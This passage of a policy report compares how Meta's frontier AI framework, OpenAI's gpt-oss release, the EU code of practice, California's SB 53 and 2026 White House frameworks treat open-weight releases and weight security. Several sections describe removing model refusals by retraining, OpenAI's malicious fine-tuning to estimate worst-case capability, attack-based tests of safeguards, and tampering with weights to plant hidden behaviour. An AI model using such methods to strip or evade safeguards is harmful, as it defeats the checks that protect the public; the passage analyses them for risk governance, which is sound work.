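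The "stop development" measure can also be temporary. When a model reaches the critical level, Meta pauses and checks whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, which can lower the model's level to high. This makes sense because a scenario covers only part of the path to a catastrophe, but it lets Meta change a threshold just after a model has crossed it, without outside approval.

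### "Uniquely enable" and "significant uplift"

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and added that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A model meets the lower bar of significant uplift if it greatly improves someone's performance on key tasks needed for a catastrophe, even if that person still could not complete a scenario.

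Neither test sets a numerical threshold. Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts deliberate and senior managers approve the final assessment. Two careful teams could therefore assign the same model to different levels.

The Center for AI Policy criticised the word "uniquely", asking whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also enable the scenario. Under the framework's definition, a model is not critical if another would serve an attacker just as well, because the scenario could occur without it. The framework addresses human experts less directly, but Meta described its outcomes in terms of who could cause them and at what cost. An expert's ability to make a weapon does not show that an unskilled group could make one without the model.

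This definition leaves a gap in the table. A model that enables a scenario, but not uniquely, is not critical, and on a literal reading it isn't high either, because the high level covers only models that do not enable any scenario. Meta would presumably ask how much the model adds to what people can already do and, if it adds little, treat it as moderate and release it.

How much uplift a model appears to give depends heavily on the baseline. In its framework's glossary, Meta described uplift studies as experiments that compare people who have the new model with people who have only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". These studies test marginal risk. There is a good argument for this approach, since withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

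The baseline has two weaknesses, however. It includes closed models, which have safeguards that an equally capable open-weight model would lack. It also rises with every release. If Meta published five models in a row, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last, none might give significant uplift over its predecessor, even if the fifth gave attackers a great deal more help than they had before the first. Meta could reply that competitors would have raised the baseline anyway, which is often true, but every developer can make that argument.

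The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta looks for "all" of the abilities a scenario requires, so a model that helped with only one important step would escape some mitigations. This criticism is fair for the critical level but has less force for the high level, where significant help with key tasks is enough to stop a release. The group was also correct, for version 1.1, that Meta considered only misuse and not harm from AI systems acting on their own.

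The scope of Meta's framework is also uncertain. The introduction applied it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as in the Seoul text, but the glossary defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" them. A model that equalled its best rivals, as Meta said Llama 3.1 405B did, would be covered by the introduction but not by the glossary.

### Who approves a release

At Meta, research and product teams review the risk that remains after mitigation, and a "leadership team" then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. Outside experts take part where the company considers it appropriate. Meta did not name the leaders or give anyone outside the company a veto.

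Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the framework's processes. This makes open release subject to the framework's risk levels, but it also shows that Meta regarded open release as the normal outcome. Meta put this more strongly in its announcement of the framework, where it called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to America's lead in technology.

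Meta also promised to weigh benefits against risks for every model below the critical level. Read literally, that includes high-risk models, which Meta will not release according to the table. The table is more specific and has no exception for useful models, so the better reading is that benefits can affect how Meta releases a moderate-risk model but cannot justify releasing a high-risk one.

### A model that is safe only behind filters

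Suppose Meta trains a model that gives significant help with attacks on company networks. Filters on Meta's servers would reduce the risk to moderate, but they would not apply to a published copy that people run on their own computers.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework supports the sensible option of offering the model through a server and keeping the weights private. Its evaluations consider whether risks will stay within the thresholds under the "target release approach". Its examples of mitigations include misuse filtering and blocking users in certain places, which both require control of the server. The model would therefore be moderate risk as a filtered service but high risk as a download.

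Meta never wrote this rule down in one place, though, and the table has only one decision for each level. The glossary defines "release" to include use in Meta's own products, so "do not release" would keep a high-risk model out of WhatsApp. Elsewhere, Meta promised only that it would not release such a model "externally", and it is unclear whether putting a model in a Meta app counts as an external release.

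A larger omission is that version 1.1 does not mention fine-tuning by users as a threat. Meta said it would test a model in a way that accounts for tools an attacker might use and for how the model's capabilities "might be enhanced", and further training is an obvious way to enhance an open-weight model. But a Meta team could have found a model's refusals strong in testing and approved publication without checking how easily a user could remove them.

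### What changed in version 2

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is version 2 of the same document. Its change log lists the main revisions, including replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Significant uplift, or uniquely enabling a scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
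| High-risk model | Do not release | Deploy if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical model | Stop development | Continue only with sufficient safeguards |
| Retraining by users | Not mentioned as a threat | Part of the tests before open release |
| Final decision | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Future open releases | Meta intends to continue them | No such statement |

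Meta's procedure for high-risk models has changed less than the new, more permissive-looking labels suggest. Under version 1.1, Meta would already have added safeguards to a high-risk model and released it once the risk fell to moderate. Version 2 states this openly and assigns the risk level before safeguards are in place, so readers can see how much depends on the safeguards.

Version 2 of Meta's framework has a stricter main test. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor", which is much easier to satisfy than "an essential controlling factor". This removes most of the difficulty with "uniquely", which Meta kept only for one part of the critical level. Version 2 also covers loss of control over AI systems, which the Center for AI Policy had found missing.

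Meta also changed the baseline. An outcome now qualifies if people could not bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". A catastrophe therefore stays on Meta's list even if another company's model already makes it possible. But the glossary still describes uplift studies in which the comparison group may use existing AI models. If its evaluators follow the glossary, Meta could still discount dangers that earlier models have created.

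Version 2 of Meta's framework gives a much clearer answer for the model that is safe only behind filters. Meta judges safeguards against the attackers that each kind of release would face. For a closed model, these are people who send it cleverly written requests, and for an open-weight model they also include people who can change its behaviour "through continued training". Meta promises to train the model in the dangerous subject before publishing weights or selling access to fine-tuning, to estimate the most the model could do. Server-side filters cannot pass such a test, so Meta could offer the model as a service but not publish it.

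Meta's cybersecurity tests begin with simple exercises in which the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. Meta confirms the high rating if, for instance, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. For an open release, Meta runs these tests after extra training to bring out the model's abilities.

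This is a demanding standard for calling a model dangerous. GLM-5.2 did not finish AISI's simulated network attack, so that result would not have met it. A model could also reach Meta's high level by producing working attacks on serious flaws in popular software, which does not require completing a network attack.

The biological safeguards are weaker. Meta's example of acceptable performance is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biological questions, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass. Meta said it "may" raise the figures when the type of deployment increases the risk. It did not set a higher figure for open weights or say whether the typical attacks include retraining, which would be the most important one.

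Version 2 also covers more models. It applies to a new model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It also applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 calculations. A model can qualify even if it is behind its competitors, so Meta has largely closed, for its own models, the gap that the Seoul definition leaves for open-weight models slightly behind the frontier.

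Meta still decides whether to release a model, and nobody outside the company has to approve. Its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, oversees the entire evaluation process and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. He also promotes the company's models. In September 2026, for example, he called a new release Meta's biggest jump in performance so far. The board oversees compliance, and staff can report violations confidentially.

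Meta promised to give outsiders more information by publishing a report on each frontier release, with the test results, the reasons for the decision and an overview of how it secures the weights. The security overview would help fill the gap that earned Meta a score of zero on weight security in the study of the White House signatories. Meta also promised to update the report when it openly releases a model that was previously closed.

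### Meta's strongest models are no longer open at launch

Meta's public position on openness had begun to shift before version 2 of its framework. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence," Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing new safety risks and careful about what it open-sourced. He gave no criteria, but the remark was far more cautious than the framework's announcement five months earlier.

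Muse Spark followed in April 2026 as a closed model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for deployment "within Meta AI", the company's own assistant, but did not clear the weights for publication. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) said that the company's new standards applied equally to open, closed and API-based models.

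Meta then applied the new table to Muse Spark 1.1. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), the company could not rule out that the model, when tested without safeguards, was high-risk in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta added several layers of mitigation, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in every area, and released the model. It could have reached the same decision by the same steps under version 1.1 of the framework, despite that version's stricter-sounding label.

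Meta returned to open release in August, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 30 billion weights and is small enough for a home computer (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) covered the release together with a new essay by Meta's chief executive, *The Future is for Everyone*. In the essay, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that the only safe path is to concentrate power. He was arguing for wide access, which Meta can also provide through closed products.

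Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model so far, on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2.

On 15 October, Meta published a model with 816 billion weights, apparently version 1.2. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) advertised that the model could run on two Apple desktop computers. The title implies that Meta had not yet published the weights of the stronger version 1.3. In late 2026, then, Meta publishes the weights of large and capable models but offers its best model first as a service, and may release that model's weights later or not at all.

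Muse Spark Open is also the hardest test so far of Meta's release rule. Meta could not rule out high risk in Muse Spark 1.1 before mitigation. If the open model is at least as capable, its release depended on safeguards that still work when users hold the weights. Meta said it gave the model "additional safety post-training" because open weights carry their own considerations, and that the results showed strong safeguards. But version 2 of Meta's framework also requires safeguards for open weights to withstand retraining by users.

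The release could still satisfy the framework. Meta might have made the open version less capable in dangerous subjects, or more thorough tests might have ruled out the high level. In the announcement, Meta wrote only that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. A late report matters more for open weights, because outside criticism that arrives after the weights are published can only influence the next release.

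The announcement also uses another new name for the framework, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The July report was based on Version 2, but by October Meta had either renamed or replaced it. The announcement does not state whether the thresholds also changed.

### OpenAI's test before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI had dealt with the problem of retraining more directly when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed that a determined user would remove the model's refusals, and tried to find out how dangerous the model could become.

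*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises where it could write and run code.

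OpenAI then compared the altered model with others. It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" capability level in its safety framework for both subjects. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities available. OpenAI therefore had evidence about both the absolute danger, measured against its own threshold, and the marginal risk of adding gpt-oss to the models anyone could already download.

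If a model stays below the threshold even after hostile training, that is more reassuring than a high refusal rate, because it matters much less whether the model's safeguards survive publication. A developer with a high-risk model has a harder task, because it must show that attackers cannot bring out abilities the model already has.

OpenAI's test measured what its researchers achieved with the techniques of mid-2025, but attackers can keep trying for years with better tools. It covered only two subjects, so it provides little evidence about other harms. OpenAI also used a threshold designed for its models in general, whereas Z.AI and Concordia AI later recommended a lower one for open weights. And gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, which made the test easier to pass. The harder case would be a developer that tested its strongest model, got a bad result and withheld the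 weights.

In version 2 of its framework, published eight months later, Meta makes a standing promise to run much the same test. OpenAI's test is more useful evidence for now, because the company published what it did and how the altered model compared with others.

### Other signatories that publish weights

Many open-weight developers had no framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. At least nine are Seoul signatories that have published the weights of a language model: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, G42, xAI, Nvidia and Naver. Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, IBM, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute are not on the list. METR compiled it before Meta renamed its framework in April 2026, so some of these six may have published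 a framework since.

The missing companies include several whose business or public mission centres on open models. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, keep their strongest models closed, so they could follow a strict rule on publishing weights without giving up much.

xAI has a Risk Management Framework and Nvidia a Frontier AI Risk Assessment, but having a framework doesn't mean having a separate rule for open release. If Z.AI and Concordia AI are right that no developer has separate thresholds for open weights, both companies apply to a download whatever thresholds they apply to a closed service. Their best-known early releases reveal little about how this works in practice, because xAI published Grok-1 before the Seoul summit and Nvidia published Nemotron-4 340B before it signed.

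Zhipu.ai, now Z.AI, missed the deadline for publishing a company framework but later co-wrote the most detailed guidance on open-weight risk by any signatory. The guidance recommends what developers in general should do and is not a promise about Z.AI's own models. The company's staged release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of its practice, but it does not show what test result would have made Z.AI keep the weights private.

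## Later rules on open-weight models: the EU code, California's SB 53 and the 2026 White House framework

Meta and OpenAI decide whether to publish model weights under frameworks they wrote and can change. Since 2025, three government texts have also addressed model weights. Under the European Union's code of practice, the duty to protect a model's weights ends once anyone can download them. California's SB 53 writes into law the phrase "unreleased model weights", which comes from the 2023 White House commitments. The White House's 2026 testing framework reportedly excludes open models.

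### The EU code's security commitment

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* pointed out.

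Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

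Commitment 6 is about security. Signatories undertake to protect their models and the buildings and machines that hold them, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. The commitment has two limits, and both concern published weights:

- Signatories must keep the protections in place until the model's parameters, the code's word for weights, are publicly available for download or securely deleted.
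- A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters are publicly available for download.

Under the first limit, a developer must keep guarding a closed model's weights after the model goes on sale, a point the White House left open in 2023. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU duty ends at public release or decommissioning. The code refers to downloading, so a release counts only if the public can download the weights. The duty therefore continues when a company sells access to a model through its own servers, or when it shares the weights with a few approved researchers, as Meta did with the original LLaMA.

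The code does not specify who has to make the parameters available for the exemption to apply. On a literal reading, the developer's duty to protect a closed model's weights would end if a thief posted them on BitTorrent. The drafters probably had deliberate publication in mind, and signatories also agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The literal reading would make little difference to the leaked weights, since there would be little left to protect, but under the second limit it could let a leak of one strong model exempt every weaker one.

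The second limit is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a company that launches the world's best closed model in January could be exempt before the end of the year without having published any weights itself. It would still have commercial reasons to protect its weights, and the AI Act's own requirement of adequate cybersecurity contains no such exemption.

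"Inferior" is also hard to apply. A closed model might be worse than the best downloadable one at writing, coding and mathematics but better at designing pathogens. Its overall capabilities are arguably inferior, yet a thief would gain the ability that the code is meant to contain. Comparing dangerous abilities one by one makes more sense, and the rule on interpretation supports this approach, but the exemption does not state it explicitly.

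Where commitment 6 applies, it is much more specific than commitment 3. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the code includes specific measures to protect the parameters of unreleased models. Companies keep a register of every device that stores a copy, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and run background checks on staff who could access them. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

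### What the EU code requires before and after publication

The exemption and the end date apply only to commitment 6. The rest of the safety and security chapter applies to downloadable models as it does to others, and it includes a release condition.

In the EU, the important moment is when a developer places a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble lists direct download as one way to do this, and a commercial developer can place a model on the market without charging for it. The EU rules therefore largely avoid a question that the Seoul text leaves open, which is whether publishing weights counts as "deploying" a model.

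A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least once before that moment. It must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safety or security measures and start again from the first step. Signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and must otherwise act, for instance by restricting access or keeping the model off the market.

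The code also requires safety measures to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. A filter on the developer's server would therefore do little to justify publishing the weights, which users could run without it. One of the code's examples of a safety measure is to withhold the parameters from public download at first and widen access in stages, much as Z.AI later did with GLM-5.3.

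Each signatory still writes its own acceptance criteria, which must include risk tiers. It has to justify the criteria and describe the protections it would need at each tier. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that the criteria must be measurable. The Seoul commitments gave companies a similar freedom, but the EU code also requires signatories to give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, within five business days of confirming it. The Office can then see where a company has set its limits before the public learns of a problem. Signatories must also report to the Office on how they assessed each model.

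Independent evaluators must normally assess the model too. A signatory can skip this if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code. To show this, it needs detailed knowledge of the other model, such as its architecture and test results. A company usually has that knowledge only about its own models and open ones. So when one developer publishes its weights, a competitor can sometimes avoid an external evaluation.

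After release, signatories must monitor the model, take account of serious incidents and review their frameworks at least every 12 months. They also define trigger points for lighter tests, and the code suggests changes in user access as one trigger. Moving a model from a paid service to a public download is an obvious case for new tests, and it also makes monitoring much harder.

The Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. A recall would stop a company from distributing the weights and offering the model, but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Most of the risks of an open-weight model therefore have to be found in the assessment before release.

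### Who signed the code

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several companies that publish many of their models also signed, among them Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on weights. Nvidia and the major Chinese developers were not on the list.

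Meta refused to sign the EU code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His statement did not single out the provisions on open weights, so it is not evidence that Meta objected to them in particular. Those provisions are fairly favorable to a company that publishes its weights, since its security duty ends on the day of release.

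By refusing to sign the code, Meta gave up a convenient way to prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act's duties on systemic risk still apply to any company that offers a covered model in Europe, and non-signatories must satisfy the Commission by other means. Meta's own framework, which since April 2026 has required tests that include retraining before an open release, partly overlaps with these requirements.

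### "Unreleased model weights" in California law

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B falls below it. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

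California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, the seventh of which is using cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

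The wording differs from the 2023 phrase in three small ways. Legislators dropped the word "proprietary", which removes the doubt over whether "proprietary and unreleased" described one group of weights or two. They added modification, so the clause also covers tampering with the weights without copying them, for example to plant a hidden behaviour. They also replaced "unsanctioned release" with unauthorised "transfer", which includes a theft that never becomes public. The clause still doesn't cover publication by the developer, because that is an authorised transfer.

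SB 53 defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". The state's attorney general and the courts, rather than commentators, must therefore settle the old question of whether the weights of a closed model already on sale count as unreleased. The law separately defines "deploy" as making a model available to others. Legislators could have used that term to cover only the weights of undeployed models, but they applied "unreleased" to the weights themselves. A court would have good reason to find that the clause protects a closed model's weights for as long as the company keeps them private.

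Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists weight security among the things a company's disclosure must describe, but the clause does not set a level of security. A company could satisfy this part of the law by describing modest protections and following them. In 2023, a critic who thought a company had neglected its weights had to hope for a case about deceptive practices. Under SB 53, failure to comply with a published framework is itself a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each one. That gives companies a reason to secure their weights as described, but also to describe little. They are also allowed to redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

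SB 53's incident-reporting rules also cover theft of weights. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, in the definition of a "critical safety incident". Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. In the enacted law, however, a breach of this kind counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers do not have to report theft alone under this provision.

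### What SB 53 asks of a developer that publishes weights

SB 53, enacted in 2025, relies on disclosure and on holding companies to their own frameworks. It does not forbid the publication of any model. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights must issue a transparency report before or at the same time. The report covers basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* explains that the duty arises whenever a company makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party. People who download weights are third parties, and the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available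 for copying and modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the duty applies to all frontier developers, including smaller ones.

Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a model card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it supplied a model card and promised a full evaluation report later. If the model is above the compute threshold, SB 53 allows the full report to come later only if the card or another document published by the release date contained the required summaries.

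SB 53 holds companies to their own rules on open-weight releases, so a company without such rules faces no equivalent constraint. Each framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and the company must then follow it. Meta's framework promises that safeguards for open weights will hold up against people who retrain the model. If Meta published the weights of a covered model without meeting that standard, it would break a promise that California can enforce.

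A developer can still change its framework, but the law requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company that raised a threshold so it could release a model would therefore have to explain the change publicly, though possibly after releasing the weights.

SB 53 also treats marginal risk differently from the EU code. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if people can find much the same information elsewhere, but not if the only other source is a foundation model (in practice, another large AI model). A developer may therefore discount help that is available in textbooks, but not help that is available only from a rival's open-weight model. The law thus avoids the rising baseline that weakens Meta's uplift studies. The EU exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one uses such a baseline, although only for security.

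### The framework shown to companies in August 2026

On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system for the government to test advanced models before companies release them. Officials previewed the resulting framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. The White House did not publish it, so its contents are known only through people who attended or heard about the meetings.

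According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models and reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release.

The government has 30 days to review a covered model before release. During that time, the company limits its employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. These measures resemble the access and storage rules in commitment 3, but they last for a fixed period and require better records. A developer of open models would have no such duty under the framework, even in the weeks before publication, when its weights are still private.

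The reported definition is awkward because every model is closed until someone releases its weights. Before launch, officials can only tell an open model from a closed one by asking what the developer intends. A developer may also launch a model as a service and plan to publish its weights later, as Meta did with version 1.2 of Muse Spark. If the framework treats such a model as closed, the government could review it at its first launch, and publishing the weights later would need no new review. If the framework treats it as open because of the planned release, the government might never review it. It is unclear from published reporting which reading is right.

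The phrase "once they've been released" applies to models whose weights are already public, so it also leaves open whether officials could ask a company to delay an open release. The framework would give them little basis for asking, since it is voluntary and covers only closed models.

### Reasons for leaving open models out, and objections

The White House had not explained the exclusion when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* appeared that week. The article suggested two likely reasons. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective. The administration may also have wanted American companies to publish more models and compete with cheap Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

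The second explanation, a wish for more American open models, is more convincing. It fits both the exclusion and the official's public remarks, though it remains an inference about motive. Removable safeguards are a problem for a review that tests safeguards, but this framework was meant to test what models can do in cyberattacks. A capability test is just as informative for an open model, and the result is more urgent because the developer cannot withdraw the weights after release.

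Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy gave a more practical explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Hoefer described the framework as a way for the government to cooperate with developers before release, and said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. A source familiar with the discussions said companies take part to keep the government's goodwill, which Chinese developers do not care about. This explains why the framework would fail with Chinese models but not why it excludes American open models, since Meta and Nvidia have plenty of reasons to want that goodwill.

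Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, worried that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution observed that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and concluded that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. The government had considered separate measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against their use. These would limit who may use a foreign model in the United States but would not set a standard for when an American company may publish its own.

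Others objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there could be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the decision, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the document. Defenders cited national security and said the framework was still changing. Secrecy is a particular problem for developers of open models, who have to rely on leaks to learn that they are exempt and where the exemption ends.

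The exemption may not be permanent. Sources told Mitchell that officials at the 4 August meeting said adding open-weight models was under consideration. That would require a different definition of a covered model, and probably a decision about what happens when the government dislikes the result. The sources described no timetable or proposed wording.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to hypothetical systems that surpass humans (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

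The companies promised four layers of control. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes them in order:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
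3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

Neither this account nor the similar one in Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions model weights or open models. They report no promise to secure weights like the one in 2023, no limit on publishing weights and no exemption for developers that publish them. Both describe the layers in detail, so they would probably have included a prominent rule on weights or open models.

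This silence neither permits nor prohibits open-weight release. As reported, the accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and Meta and Nvidia signed it without any reported reservation for the weights they publish. They would have difficulty carrying out the accord's first layer in full, because after publication a company can monitor only the copies on its own servers. An auditor might reasonably ask how the company dealt with this limit before release, but the accord as reported does not require auditors to ask.

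*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the commitment as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and that refers only vaguely to possible later laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies, including xAI's owner SpaceX, are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Those standards could cover weight security or open releases.

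### The same model under three rules

The EU code, SB 53 and the August framework can treat the same model differently at the same moment. The table covers only the duty to secure weights and assumes the model is above each text's size or capability threshold unless the first column indicates otherwise.

| Situation | EU code, commitment 6 | SB 53, weights clause | August 2026 framework, as reported |
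|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model that the developer will sell as a closed service | Applies | Applies | Applies during the 30-day review |
| Finished model whose weights the developer will publish next month | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Closed model already on sale | Applies | Applies, on the better reading | No duty reported after the review |
| Published weights | Ended at publication | Does not apply | Does not apply |
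| Closed model weaker than one anyone can download | Exempt | Applies | Probably does not apply, because the model is not state-of-the-art |

The EU code's security duty ends when a model's weights become publicly available, but a signatory must find the risks of publication acceptable before releasing them. SB 53 has nearly the same effect on security because it covers only "unreleased" weights, a term it does not define. However, under SB 53 the decision to publish is only as strict as the company's own framework.

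Excluding open models from the start has a different effect, because coverage then depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. Suppose two American companies finish equally capable models on the same day, and one plans to sell access while the other plans to publish the weights. Under the EU code and SB 53, both must protect their weights at that point. Under the August framework, as reported, only the first company would secure its model and give the government 30 days to test it, even though the second company's model could not be recalled once published.

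## Is the limit to unreleased weights a loophole?

Under the August 2026 framework, a company that plans to publish a model's weights reportedly has no duty to secure them beforehand. The White House and Seoul commitments do protect in-scope weights until publication, but neither limits the security pledge's biggest exception, which is that the company may publish the weights itself. The charge that this is a loophole amounts to the following argument:

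1. Companies should guard weights because dangerous people might obtain them.
2. Publishing weights gives them to everyone, including dangerous people.
3. A pledge that tries to prevent leaks but permits publication therefore defeats its own purpose.

Published critics have usually made only part of this argument. Paul Scharre and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security objected to the White House fact sheet's sentence on release, which Scharre called "a gaping hole", rather than to the word "unreleased". Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI put the underlying worry more simply in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

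### Why companies guard weights

Weights are worth guarding to protect a company's property as well as to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. Under White House commitment 3, companies are to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and the theft of those weights can hurt a company even if it has given away other models. A competitor that stole Muse Spark 1.3, for example, would do Meta considerable harm even though Meta has published a weaker version.

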